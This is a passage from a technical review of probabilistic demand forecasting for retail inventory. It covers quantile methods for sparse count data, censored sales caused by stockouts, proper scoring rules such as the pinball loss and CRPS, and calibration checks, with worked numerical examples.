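Whole-number sales also make quantile estimates unstable. If a product sells nothing on exactly half of all days, the median of sales over an odd number of past days is zero in half of all samples and at least one in the other half, however long the history. If demand depends on a feature such as price, the true quantile jumps, say from 1 to 2, as the price falls, and a straight line can't follow the jump.

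Machado and Santos Silva (2005), in *Quantiles for counts*, smooth the data so that standard quantile regression applies. Their method, called jittering, adds a random number between 0 and 1 to every count. If k is the τ quantile of the count, the τ quantile of the jittered count is

k + (τ − F(k − 1)) / P(D = k).

For the example product at τ = 0.85, k is 2 and the jittered quantile is 2 + 0.05/0.10 = 2.5. Rounding up and subtracting one returns 2. The forecaster fits the regression to the jittered data, repeats this with fresh random numbers and averages the results.

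The added noise can swamp the data when counts are very small, as *Bayesian density regression for count data* (2014) points out. If a part sells one unit in one month out of twenty, its monthly sales have a variance of 0.0475, and the noise adds 0.083. *Model-aware Quantile Regression for Discrete Data* (2018) replaces the uniform noise with an interpolation based on the assumed distribution of the count, so the forecaster has to choose a distribution after all.

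Mid-quantiles avoid the random numbers. The mid-distribution function counts only half of the probability at each value:

G(y) = P(D ≤ y) − 0.5 × P(D = y).

For the example product, G is 0.30, 0.70, 0.85, 0.93 and 0.98 at 0 to 4 units. Joining these points with straight lines gives a mid-quantile for every level between 0.30 and 0.98. The mid-median is 0.5 units, and it moves smoothly when demand changes slightly, whereas the ordinary median stays at zero. Geraci and Farcomeni (2019), in *Mid-quantile regression for discrete responses*, estimate G for each combination of features, then fit regression coefficients to it. In their simulations this was more stable than jittering, though they warn that the result may not generalise. They tested levels from 0.2 to 0.8, which are lower than the levels most planners stock to. A mid-quantile is also not a stock level. At level 0.9 it is 2.6 units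 for the example product, which rounds to 3, but 2 units already cover 90% of days.

### Count distributions

A forecaster can assume a distribution that produces whole numbers instead of smoothing the counts. The usual choices are the Poisson distribution and, where the variance exceeds the mean, the negative binomial. A zero-inflated Poisson distribution adds days on which demand is certain to be zero. If such days have probability π and the Poisson mean on the others is λ, the probability of no demand is π + (1 − π) × e^(−λ). A hurdle model is similar but uses one model for whether there is any demand and another for the amount when there is some.

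The table shows three of these distributions fitted to the example product, which has a mean of 0.74 and a variance of 1.23. The Poisson distribution matches the mean, the negative binomial matches the mean and variance, and the zero-inflated Poisson matches the mean and the share of zeros.

| Distribution | F(0) | F(1) | F(2) | F(3) | 0.95 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 3 |
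| Poisson | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 2 |
| Negative binomial | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 3 |
| Zero-inflated Poisson | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 3 |

A planner who used the Poisson distribution would stock 2 units and run out on 10% of days instead of the intended 5% or fewer. Real sales also fit the Poisson distribution poorly. Ziel (2021), in *M5 Competition Uncertainty*, examined 30,490 series of daily Walmart sales from a public forecasting competition. The variance exceeded the mean in almost all of them, and fitted Poisson distributions had far too few zeros. Negative binomial distributions came much closer.

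The Poisson distribution can still be useful. When Ziel let the parameters depend on recent sales, weekday, store and item, the Poisson and negative binomial models both had a pinball loss about 8% lower than ARIMA, a standard time-series model. Part of the variance in raw sales probably comes from changes in the mean, which the features explain. Choosing the best of seven distributions separately for each group of similar products reduced the loss by more than 10% relative to ARIMA, and the zero-inflated Poisson was chosen for about 6% of items.

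The tail of the forecast distribution matters more at higher quantile levels. Among the methods of Damato and colleagues, a hurdle model with Poisson order sizes had a scaled pinball loss of 0.084 at the 0.995 level on monthly demand for car parts, against 0.045 for a negative binomial model. Fitting a distribution also helped on these data, where each part had only 12 or 18 months of training history. Using those months directly as the forecast distribution gave a loss of 0.100, and fitting a distribution to them cut it to 0.052. On daily Walmart sales with about 1,900 days per product, the two approaches were nearly equal, at 0.078 and 0.079.

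Damato and colleagues also propose a model based on the Tweedie distribution, which treats demand in a period as the sum of a random number of orders of random size. The distribution has a long upper tail and gives zero demand a positive probability. This model and the negative binomial one were the most consistent across the four sets, although neither was best on all of them.

Amazon researchers Savorgnan, Ghai and colleagues (2025) combine the two approaches in *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* to forecast how many units each warehouse ships. Their neural network outputs a separate probability for each small count and a single probability for all larger counts, which it spreads over those counts using forecast quantiles. They chose this design because pure quantile models are often poorly calibrated when most of the data is at or near zero.

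### Very sparse assortments

An online shop can list far more slow sellers than a physical one. *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* (Long, Bui and colleagues, 2023) uses 246,361 daily sales series from one department of Tokopedia, an Indonesian e-commerce company. More than 99% of the series were intermittent or lumpy, and the intermittent ones had no sales on 96% of days.

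Their method forecasts groups of near-identical products, such as all versions of one phone, and then divides the forecast among them in four steps:

1. A model trained on all the groups forecasts each group's mean sales.
2. The forecaster turns this mean into a Poisson or negative binomial distribution for the group.
3. Each product receives a part of the group's mean equal to its share of past sales.
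4. The product's own mean, with its past variance if the distribution is negative binomial, determines its distribution.

Suppose a phone is forecast to sell 4 units a day and the green version accounts for 10% of past sales. The green version's mean is then 0.4 units a day. If the variance of its past daily sales is 0.8, its 0.99 quantile is 4 units under a negative binomial distribution and 2 under a Poisson.

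The researchers compared the top-down method with LightGBM models trained directly on the products with the pinball loss, which needed a separate model for each quantile level and each of 28 days ahead. The comparison used a sample of 17,926 series and the levels 0.1 and 0.9. For products in the intermittent groups, the average scaled pinball loss was 0.1742 for the direct models and 0.1741 for a simple linear regression with the top-down method. Training took 5,287 minutes for the direct models and 7 for the regression. For groups with frequent but erratic sales, the direct models were about 8% better, with a loss of 0.2068 against 0.2252.

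Forecasts taken from each product's own past quantiles, without a model, scored 0.1801 in the intermittent groups, about 4.5% worse than the best score, 0.1724 from the DeepAR network. The small gap may mean that there is little to predict, but the test was also undemanding. If a product sells nothing on 96% of days, its 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles are both zero, so scores at these levels are of little use for judging forecasts for a service target of 97% or 99%.

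The method depends heavily on the variance estimate. On the Walmart data, which covers more than five years, the negative binomial version did worse than the Poisson version at product level. Long and colleagues suggest that the older years no longer described current sales, and recommend estimating the variance from recent data only.

### Sales capped by stock

A zero in a sales record can mean that nobody wanted the product or that the shelf was empty. In general, sales are the smaller of demand and stock:

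sales = min(demand, stock).

Statisticians call demand censored when the records show only a minimum for it. Suppose a shop stocks 20 units every morning and sells out on 30% of days. The sales figures give correct quantiles up to level 0.7. Above that, every quantile of sales is 20, whether demand on the sold-out days was 21 or 200. Dropping those days makes the estimates worse, because they are the days with the highest demand.

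Hssaine and Sinclair (2024) prove in *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* that the extra cost of deciding from such records shrinks towards zero as they accumulate, provided the highest past stock level was above the optimal one. Otherwise, some extra cost remains in the worst case, even with infinitely many records. The shop with 20 units can therefore find the best stock level for a critical ratio of 0.6 but not for 0.9.

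Their algorithm uses only the records from days with the highest stock level and estimates how often demand stayed below that level. If this share is clearly above the critical ratio, it returns the ordinary quantile. If the share is clearly below the ratio, it returns a stock level that limits the worst possible loss. To calculate that level, it needs the planner to supply an upper bound on the optimal stock. If the share is neither clearly above nor clearly below the ratio, it returns the highest past stock level. A planner who wants to do better has to make an assumption about the tail of the demand distribution or occasionally stock more than usual to see how much sells.

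### Powell's censored quantile regression

When stock varies from day to day, the well-stocked days can teach a model about the others. Powell (1984) developed the method for the median of data with a lower limit of zero, and Powell (1986), in *Censored regression quantiles*, extended it to other quantiles. For stockouts, it chooses the coefficients that minimise

the sum over all days of the pinball loss between sales and min(forecast, stock).

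Suppose the 0.9 quantile forecast is 26 units, the stock was 20 and all 20 sold. Ordinary quantile regression compares 20 with 26, giving a loss of 0.6 that pulls the forecast down, although demand may well have been 26 or more. Powell's method compares 20 with min(26, 20) = 20, so the loss is zero. If the forecast had been 17, the loss would be 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 under either method, since demand was at least 20.

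The method works because capping demand never reverses the order of two outcomes. The 0.9 quantile of sales is therefore the 0.9 quantile of demand or the stock, whichever is smaller. When the data record sales, the expected pinball loss is lowest at the true quantile of sales. With the correct coefficients, min(forecast, stock) equals that quantile every day, so no other coefficients can have a lower expected loss. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution.

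Koenker's *Censored Quantile Regression Redux* describes two practical difficulties. The method needs the stock level for every day, including days without a stockout. The total loss is also not convex, so an algorithm can stop at a solution that is only locally best. In simulations, searching for the global minimum sometimes gave worse estimates, because in small samples that minimum could lie very far from the true coefficients. Koenker's software therefore starts from the ordinary quantile regression estimate and reduces the loss step by step. Where the forecast is above the stock, small changes to it do not affect the loss, so the method still needs enough days with stock above the quantile in question.

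### The downward spiral

Ignoring stockouts can start a loop in which low stock caps sales, the capped sales lower the next forecast, and the lower forecast reduces the stock again. Suppose demand is normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and a planner tries to cover demand in 90% of periods by stocking the mean plus 1.28 standard deviations. The first stock level is 125.6. Sales capped at that level have a mean of 99.0 and a standard deviation of 18.3, so the next stock level is 122.5. If the planner re-estimates the mean and standard deviation from a long run of sales each time, the stock settles near 121, which covers demand in only 85% of periods.

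A planner who stocks to the 0.9 quantile of past sales will correct a stock level that is too high, but not one that is too low. Sales can't exceed stock, so when stock is too low, the 0.9 quantile of sales equals the stock level and the planner keeps stocking the same amount.

The decline can be much steeper when the forecast follows recent sales closely. Pedregal and Trapero (2024), in *Censored Data Forecasting*, simulated a shop that restocked daily for a year, using each day's forecast to set the next day's stock. With standard exponential smoothing, which updates the forecast after each new observation, stock fell systematically after a stockout. They concede that a real manager would step in before stock fell that far.

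Their remedy is a Tobit model, which assumes normally distributed errors and treats a sold-out day as evidence that demand was at least as high as the stock. Its accuracy was the same for all service targets from 80% to 99%, while standard smoothing was least accurate at the low targets, where stockouts are most common. A version that used hourly sales up to the moment of the stockout did even better. These results come from simulated demand with normal errors, so the model's main assumption was guaranteed to hold.

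### Stockouts and promotions together

Promotions can distort sales in the opposite direction from stockouts. Ye, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Learning Framework for Quantile Demand Forecasting in E-commerce*, treat both cases as censoring at the Chinese company Meituan. Sales on a sold-out day are a lower limit on demand, while sales on a day with an unplanned promotion are an upper limit on baseline demand, meaning what demand would have been without the promotion. The framework forecasts baseline demand, so its forecasts do not show how much to stock for a promotion.

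The model is a Transformer, a type of neural network, that outputs the whole quantile function as 20 straight-line segments. To train it, the researchers extend a method that Stephen Portnoy introduced in 2003, which splits each censored observation in two. Suppose a product sold out at 20 units and the model currently puts 20 at its 0.7 quantile. Demand was above 20, and given that, the probability that it was still below the 0.9 quantile is

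(0.9 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7) = 2/3.

For the 0.9 quantile, the training loss therefore places two-thirds of the observation's weight at 20 and one-third at a very large number. The size of that number hardly matters, because the gradient of the pinball loss depends only on whether the observation lies above or below the forecast. The loss treats promotion days the same way, except that it places the remaining weight at a very low number. The weights depend on the model's own quantiles, so the algorithm recalculates them during training.

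Ye and colleagues prove that the true quantile minimises the expected loss if the weights are correct and the censoring is independent of demand, given the features. Independence is doubtful for promotions because the company launches them in reaction to events. If slow sales are one of those events, the promotion depends on demand. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that unobserved factors could violate the condition, but they expect features such as price to absorb most of the effect.

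They tested the method on two of Meituan's grocery services, using 30 days of training data and four test days in late 2023. The group-buying service Youxuan had 8.52 million records, of which about 20% were sold-out days and 4% promotion days. The online supermarket Maicai had 18.07 million, of which 19% were sold-out days and 6% promotion days. The main measure was calibration error, calculated by dividing each censored outcome among the probability ranges where it could lie. On Maicai the error was 0.05, compared with 0.07 for the next-best method and 0.17 for a model trained without the censored records. On Youxuan it was 0.040, slightly higher than a log-normal model's 0.039, but the log-normal forecasts were 41% wider.

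True demand on censored days is unknown, so this measure relies partly on each model's own probabilities. In simulated data, where the researchers knew the true demand, the new method scored 44% lower on this measure than the next-best method. But its calibration error against true demand was 0.486, barely below the 0.492 for a model that left out the censored records.

In a seven-day trial, Meituan randomly assigned products to the new model or its existing algorithm. For the same share of products sold out, the new model had 8% less overstock. The researchers do not describe the existing algorithm, so it is unclear from the trial how much of this gain came from the new model's treatment of censoring.

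## Scoring a predictive distribution

To choose between forecasting methods, a planner needs to score each one by comparing its past forecasts with the demand that followed. The score must cover the whole predictive distribution, or at least the quantiles that matter for the decision. It should also give forecasters no incentive to report a distribution they do not believe.

### Proper scores

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if an honest forecast has the best expected score. Let S(P, y) be the score of the predictive distribution P when demand turns out to be y, with lower scores better, and suppose the forecaster believes that demand follows the distribution Q. The score is proper if

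expected S(Q, y) ≤ expected S(P, y) for every P,

where both expectations assume that demand does follow Q. It is strictly proper if no other forecast does as well as Q.

Some reasonable-looking scores favor a dishonest forecast over an honest one. Suppose a company ranks its forecasters by the average probability they gave to the demand that occurred, with higher values better. If a slow-selling product has weekly demand of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 units with probabilities of 0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, a forecaster who reports those probabilities can expect an average of 0.265, the sum of their squares. A forecaster who claims that demand will certainly be zero can expect 0.35.

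Gneiting and Raftery found the same effect in 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure. They used a normal distribution centred on the mean of five runs of a weather model, with a standard deviation of r times their spread. The runs were too similar, with typical forecast errors 1.55 times the spread of the runs. Four proper scores were best at r between 1.62 and 2.41. Two improper scores, based on the probability density at or near the outcome, were best at 0.05 and 0.02, which implies almost no uncertainty.

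### Why coverage and width are not enough

Coverage alone is a poor score because a forecaster who knows nothing about demand can reach 90% coverage at the 0.9 level. If a product always sells between one and a million units a day, the forecaster can predict a million units on nine days out of ten, chosen at random, and zero on the tenth. Average width alone is also a poor score because it is lowest when every interval is a single point.

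Choosing the narrowest interval with the right coverage also fails. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a series whose uncertainty changes from period to period and compared three kinds of 95% interval over 100,000 forecasts. The interval score in the last column is a proper score that combines interval width and misses.

| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quantiles for each period | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
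| Same interval in every period | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Narrowest on average | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The narrowest intervals shrank to a single point when uncertainty was greatest but were too wide in calm periods, which made up for the lost coverage. A retailer using such forecasts would meet its coverage target over the year but hold no safety stock in its most unpredictable weeks.

### Consistent scores for one quantile

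A score for a single quantile can't be strictly proper for the whole distribution, since two distributions can have the same 0.9 quantile and differ elsewhere. The relevant property is consistency for the τ quantile, which means that the true τ quantile has the lowest expected score. The pinball loss has this property.

Other scores are consistent too. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that, under mild conditions, they all take the form of the pinball loss between g(q) and g(y), where q is the forecast, y is the demand and g is any function that never decreases. With g(x) = log(1 + x), a miss of 10 units counts for more on a product that sells 20 units than on one that sells 2,000, and the best forecast is still the true quantile.

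Dividing the error by actual demand, as percentage errors do, changes which forecast scores best. Gneiting simulated 100,000 forecasts of a volatile price. A forecaster who always predicted 0.05 had an average absolute percentage error about one eighteenth that of a forecaster who knew the true mean each day. This measure makes severe under-forecasting look accurate, yet 44% to 52% of respondents used it in three surveys published between 1995 and 2007.

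### From pinball loss to the CRPS

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole distribution. It measures the distance between the forecast F and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual demand y:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise.

The CRPS is also twice the pinball loss integrated over all quantile levels. For x below y, the integrand is F(x)², which equals the integral of 2τ from 0 to F(x). These are the levels whose quantile q(τ) is no higher than x. Each such level therefore contributes 2τ at every x between q(τ) and y, or 2τ × (y − q(τ)) in total. For x above y, the integrand is (1 − F(x))², and the same argument gives 2(1 − τ) × (q(τ) − y) for each level whose quantile is above y. Both terms are twice the pinball loss, so

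CRPS(F, y) = 2 × ∫ pinball loss at level τ dτ, for τ from 0 to 1.

If the slow seller sells 3 units, the first formula gives 0.35² + 0.65² + 0.85² + 0.05² = 1.27. The pinball loss integrated over all levels is 0.635.

The CRPS has the same units as demand, and for a point forecast it equals the absolute error, so planners can compare point and probabilistic forecasts on one scale. Gneiting and Raftery show that the CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

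The interval score is a sum of two pinball losses. For an interval from l to u that should contain demand with probability 1 − α, it is

(u − l) + (2/α) × the distance by which demand falls outside the interval.

When demand y is inside the interval from l to u, the pinball losses at levels α/2 and 1 − α/2 are (α/2) × (y − l) and (α/2) × (u − y), which add up to α/2 times the width. Multiplying the sum by 2/α gives the interval score, and the same factor applies when demand is outside the interval. For a 95% interval from 460.8 to 539.2 and demand of 550, the interval score is 78.4 + 40 × 10.8 = 510.4. The two pinball losses are 2.23 and 10.53, and 40 times their sum is also 510.4.

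The weighted interval score combines several intervals and the median. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) shows that, with the usual weights, the score is twice the average pinball loss over all reported quantiles. The score splits into average width, a penalty for forecasting too high and a penalty for forecasting too low, so a planner can see why one method scores better than another. On influenza forecasts from 26 models, the score computed from 23 quantile levels agreed almost perfectly with the CRPS.

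An average over nine levels is a much coarser approximation. A perfect normal forecast with a standard deviation of 1 has an expected CRPS of 0.564, but twice its average pinball loss over the levels 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 is 0.617. For the nine levels of the M5 competition, a 2020 contest that used the Walmart sales Ziel studied, the figure is 0.373 because four of those levels lie in the far tails (0.005, 0.025, 0.975 and 0.995). Each average is a proper score for its own set of quantiles, but averages over different sets are not comparable.

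### The log score

The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual demand. It is strictly proper and depends only on that probability. If the slow seller sells 4 units, which had a probability of 0.05, the score is 3.0.

If the forecast gives the outcome zero probability, the log score is infinite, and so is the average over all weeks. This can easily happen with forecasts built from past observations or simulated futures, which give no probability to demand above the highest value in the sample. The organisers of a US influenza forecasting challenge capped the penalty at 10, but Bracher and colleagues note that the capped score is no longer proper. The score also needs a probability for every outcome, and a list of quantiles does not provide one beyond the highest quantile.

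If sales are whole numbers but the forecast is a continuous density, a forecaster can also make the density at the whole numbers as high as desired by putting very narrow spikes on them. According to Gneiting and Raftery, this problem came up in a 2005 forecasting challenge. It disappears if the forecaster has to state probabilities for the whole numbers, or if the score uses the cumulative distribution function.

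The log score doesn't reward a forecast for being close to the outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts for an outcome of 190, the first with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the second with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 26.8. Smaller values are better for both scores they use. The first forecast has the better log score, 9.37 against 9.69, because its heavier tail makes 190 slightly more probable. The second has the better weighted interval score, 87.8 against 103.9. If the outcome were the number of hospital beds needed, a planner who prepared for the 0.95 quantile would have had 118 beds with the first forecast and 128 with the second, so the second was more useful.

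The log score's severe penalties can be an advantage when a single surprise is very damaging. Two of the 26 influenza models had accurate centres but tails that were too thin, and they had exceptionally poor log scores but comparatively good interval scores.

### Scaling and weighting across products

To keep bestsellers from dominating an average over products, forecasters can score with the same rescaling that Van Belle and colleagues used in training:

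scaled pinball loss = (average pinball loss over the forecast periods) / (1/(n − 1) × Σ |y_t − y_(t−1)|),

where the sum runs over t = 2 to n, the n periods of training history. M5's organisers start the history at the product's first sale.

Dividing the CRPS by the average absolute change in demand from one period to the next gives a perfect forecast the same score for every product, if each period's demand is an independent draw from the same distribution. Gneiting and Raftery write the CRPS as E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|, where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. A perfect forecast therefore has an expected CRPS of ½ E|X − X′|, and the average change is E|X − X′|, so the ratio is one half. Dividing by average sales instead would give a perfect forecast 0.52 for a product with Poisson demand and a mean of 1, and 0.056 for one with a mean of 100.

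Real demand also has predictable patterns. A product that sells far more on Saturdays has large, regular changes that inflate the denominator and make its forecasts look good. A long run of zeros shrinks the denominator and makes forecasts look bad. If a spare part sold one unit in one month out of twenty, in the middle of the record, the denominator is 2/19. A median forecast that is off by one unit then has a scaled loss of 4.75. A scaled loss is therefore more informative when compared with that of a simple benchmark on the same data. Tichy (2022), of the software company Blue Yonder, groups retail forecasts into buckets by sales rate and compares the score in each bucket with benchmark values.

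Planners often report improvement over a benchmark as a percentage, called a skill score. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For one common skill score, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

Weighting products by revenue or volume can reverse a ranking of forecasting methods. Suppose product A brings in 90% of revenue and product B 10%. One method has scaled losses of 0.30 on A and 0.50 on B, and another has 0.33 and 0.35. The simple averages are 0.40 and 0.34, so the second method wins. The revenue-weighted averages are 0.320 and 0.332, so the first method wins. Revenue weights suit a planner who cares about money at risk, but they nearly ignore the slow sellers that make up most of many assortments. Volume weights emphasise cheap, fast-moving goods.

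M5 weighted each series by its revenue in the last 28 days of the training data. It also gave every level of the product hierarchy equal weight, although individual products in individual stores made up about three quarters of the series, according to Lokad, a supply-chain software company whose team came fifth.

The weights must not depend on the demand being forecast. If a planner weights each week's pinball loss by that week's sales, the best 0.9 forecast for the slow seller rises from 3 units to 4, because weeks without sales no longer count. Gneiting proves that, in general, weighting by the outcome makes the best forecast a quantile of a distorted distribution, in which each outcome's probability is multiplied by its weight.

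### An average over levels mostly measures the centre

Even a perfect forecast has a positive expected pinball loss, and for most distributions this loss is much larger near the median than in the tails. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, it equals the height of the bell curve at the quantile:

| Quantile level | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
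| Expected pinball loss | 0.399 | 0.318 | 0.175 | 0.103 | 0.058 | 0.014 |

Levels above 0.9 account for only 3.5% of this forecast's CRPS. The four far-tail levels together account for 9% of an average over the M5 levels.

A serious error in the tail therefore barely changes the average. Suppose a model puts its 0.995 quantile at 1.96, where the 0.975 quantile should be, instead of at 2.58. Demand then exceeds that quantile five times as often as it should. The pinball loss at that level rises by a third, from 0.0145 to 0.0193, but the average over the nine levels rises by only 0.3%. Shifting the median by 0.15 standard deviations would raise the average by about as much. A retailer with a 99% service target can learn very little from the CRPS about which method to use.

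### Emphasising the tail

The obvious remedy, scoring only the periods with high demand, also weights by the outcome. If a planner scores only the weeks when the slow seller sold at least 2 units, the best median forecast is 2 instead of 1. Forecasters who know the rule will exaggerate demand. *Weighted scoring rules*, in the documentation of the scoringrules software, discusses this as the forecaster's dilemma.

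Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, put a weight inside the CRPS integral, which keeps the score proper. The weight can depend on the quantile level or on the demand value. A quantile weight of τ² emphasises the upper tail, but for a normal forecast it raises the share of the score that comes from levels above 0.9 only from 3.5% to about 10%. A threshold weight of 1 above 100 units and 0 below gives the same score as replacing every value below 100 with 100, in both the forecast and the actual demand, and computing the ordinary CRPS.

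A planner who knows the critical ratio can score only the quantile at that level, since its pinball loss is proportional to the newsvendor cost. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) derives the same score for a resource that costs C per unit in advance, when each unit of unmet need costs L. The quantile to score is then the one at level 1 − C/L.

The average pinball loss at a single extreme level is a noisy score. For a normal forecast, measuring it at 0.995 with the same relative precision as at the median takes about 7.5 times as many forecasts. Short tests can also favour the wrong model. In 77% of 52-week tests, demand never exceeds a correct 0.995 forecast, so a lower forecast that demand also never exceeds has a smaller loss every week. When the costs are uncertain, averaging the loss over a few levels around the critical ratio, such as 0.9,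 0.95 and 0.975, is a sensible compromise.

### Rolling-origin evaluation

A score is useful only if the forecasts used no information from the future. In rolling-origin evaluation, the forecaster picks a past date, fits the model on data up to that date, forecasts the periods that matter for the decision and scores the result. The forecaster then moves the date forward and repeats. Losses usually grow with the horizon, and the longest horizons can dominate an average, so it helps to report each horizon separately.

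Bracher, Koster and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to forecast*, call this an imperfect imitation of real forecasting. It makes the past look more predictable than it was, because researchers choose their models knowing the whole series and historical data include corrections that arrived later.

In demand planning, information can leak from the future in several other ways:

- A feature may hold a value that nobody had at the time, such as the actual weather or a promotion that the marketing department had not yet planned.
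- A global model may learn about a holiday from other products' sales after the forecast date.
- A pretrained model's training data may include the test series, if the series are public.
- The forecaster may tune the model on the same periods used for the final comparison. Tuning on earlier origins and comparing on later ones avoids this.

### Testing whether a difference is real

A method may have a lower average score by luck. The Diebold–Mariano test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, starts from the difference d between the two methods' losses at each of n origins. Its statistic is

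average d / √(V/n), with V = γ0 + 2 × (γ1 + … + γ(h−1)),

where γ0 is the variance of d, γk is the covariance between values of d that are k periods apart, and h is the horizon. Values beyond about ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level.

V includes covariances because the forecasts overlap. Four-week-ahead forecasts made in successive weeks share three weeks of unknown future, so one surprise affects several of them. Suppose there are 52 weekly origins and the correlations between differences one, two and three weeks apart are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. V is then 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4 times the ordinary variance. A statistic that would be 2.6 if the weeks were independent is therefore 1.3, which is not significant. With few origins, the estimate of V is unreliable.

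In 2006, Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White proposed a test of whether information available at the forecast date predicts which method will do better. Two methods could have the same average loss even though one is better in promotion weeks and the other in quiet weeks. A Diebold–Mariano test would find no difference between them, but a Giacomini–White test that includes planned promotions could detect this pattern, and the planner could switch methods depending on whether a promotion is planned. The Giacomini–White test compares whole forecasting procedures, including the errors from estimating parameters on a limited training window.

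Tail scores are especially hard to test because few outcomes are informative. *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules* recommends censoring, which counts outcomes outside the region of interest instead of discarding them. This makes tests more likely to detect a real difference between forecasts.

Having many products does not make up for having few origins. M5's final test covered 28 days and more than 850,000 daily outcomes at product-store level, but a heatwave or a holiday affects thousands of series at once. In their paper on epidemic forecasts, Bracher and colleagues note that the Diebold–Mariano test has no widely accepted extension for dependence between series, and that forecasts at several horizons raise similar difficulties. A cautious approach is to average the loss differences over all products and horizons at each origin and test the resulting series, which has only one observation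 if there is only one origin.

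## Checking whether quantiles are honest

A proper score can show which of two forecasts is better, but not whether the better one is reliable. A method can have the lowest pinball loss in a comparison and still produce quantiles that lead to stockouts twice as often as their level implies. Planners can check reliability by comparing the stated probabilities with observed frequencies, and correct the forecast if the two differ.

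### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

A forecast is calibrated when its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. The simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall at or below a quantile forecast, or inside an interval. Sharpness is how narrow a predictive distribution is. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, point out that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes. They recommend choosing the sharpest of the calibrated forecasts. A sharper calibrated forecast gives a planner the same protection with less safety stock.

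In one simulation of 10,000 periods, the outcome was normal with a variance of 1 and a mean that changed every period. One forecaster knew the current mean and reported the true distribution. Another always reported the long-run distribution, which had a variance of 2. Both were calibrated over the 10,000 periods, but the second forecaster's distribution was 41% wider.

### Right over the year, wrong every December

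Suppose daily demand is normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, except in December, when the mean is 160. A planner who ignores the season and sets one stock level to cover demand on 90% of days will choose about 137.6 units. That level covers 97% of days from January to November but only 13% of days in December. The correct 0.9 quantiles are 125.6 for January to November and 185.6 for December, so the shop holds too much stock for most of the year and too little in December.

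The constant forecast of 137.6 has the right average coverage, which statisticians call unconditional calibration. Conditional calibration requires the right coverage given the circumstances, which can be the forecast itself or features such as the month or a planned promotion. Gneiting, Wolffram and colleagues (2023) build their review of quantile forecasts, *Model Diagnostics and Forecast Evaluation for Quantiles*, on this distinction. Conditioning on the forecast means checking days with a forecast of 125 units separately from days with a forecast of 185. The constant forecast passes this check because it has only one value, which leaves only the average coverage to check, but it fails when coverage is checked by month or promotion.

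### Coverage tables

The most useful check is a table of coverage for each quantile level, split by horizon, product group, season and promotion status. Forecasts often have good coverage one week ahead and poor coverage eight weeks ahead, and an average over all horizons can hide this.

Like the weights in a score, the groups must not depend on actual demand, because a correct quantile can then look wrong. For example, the slow seller's 0.9 quantile of 3 units is correct, but it covers none of the weeks in which customers wanted 4.

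Correct quantiles for counts usually cover more than their level. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) gives a two-part condition that allows for this. The share of outcomes at or below the τ quantile should be at least τ, and the share strictly below it should be at most τ. For the slow seller, 95% of outcomes are at or below 3 and 85% are below 3, so 3 passes as a 0.9 quantile.

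All these checks need demand data, not sales data. If a shop stocks exactly to its forecast quantile, sales can't exceed that quantile, so coverage measured on sales is 100% however bad the forecast is.

### The probability integral transform

The probability integral transform (PIT) checks all levels at once. For each period, it is the probability that the forecast gave to demand no higher than the actual value:

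u = F(y).

If the forecast is normal with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 20, demand of 520 gives u = 0.84, the forecast probability that demand is 520 or less. When the forecasts are correct and demand can take any value, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so a histogram of many such values is flat. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, explain that distributions that are too narrow give a U-shaped histogram, because too many outcomes land in the tails. Distributions that are too wide give a hump in the middle, and biased ones give a slope.

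For counts, F jumps, so the planner draws a random number v between 0 and 1 and uses

u = F(y − 1) + v × (F(y) − F(y − 1)).

If the slow seller sells 2 units, u is drawn at random between 0.65 and 0.85. With this change the histogram of a correct forecast is flat again. *Goodness of Fit of Probabilistic Regression Models* lists the need for random numbers as a disadvantage of the PIT. The PIT's advantage is that the same reference distribution works for every forecast. Repeating the draws shows how much of the histogram's shape is due to chance.

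A model that outputs only a few quantiles doesn't give the full distribution F, but the planner can still count the outcomes that fall below, between and above those quantiles. With quantiles at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, 10% of outcomes should fall below the lowest quantile, 40% in each of the two middle intervals, and 10% above the highest.

A flat histogram is necessary for a correct forecast but not sufficient. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery show this with an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, in which three bad forecasters take turns at random. One is always half a standard deviation too high, one half a standard deviation too low, and one reports a variance of 1.69 when the true variance is 1. Their pooled histogram is almost perfectly flat. Similarly, a retailer that over-forecasts dairy and under-forecasts bread can have a flat histogram for the whole shop.

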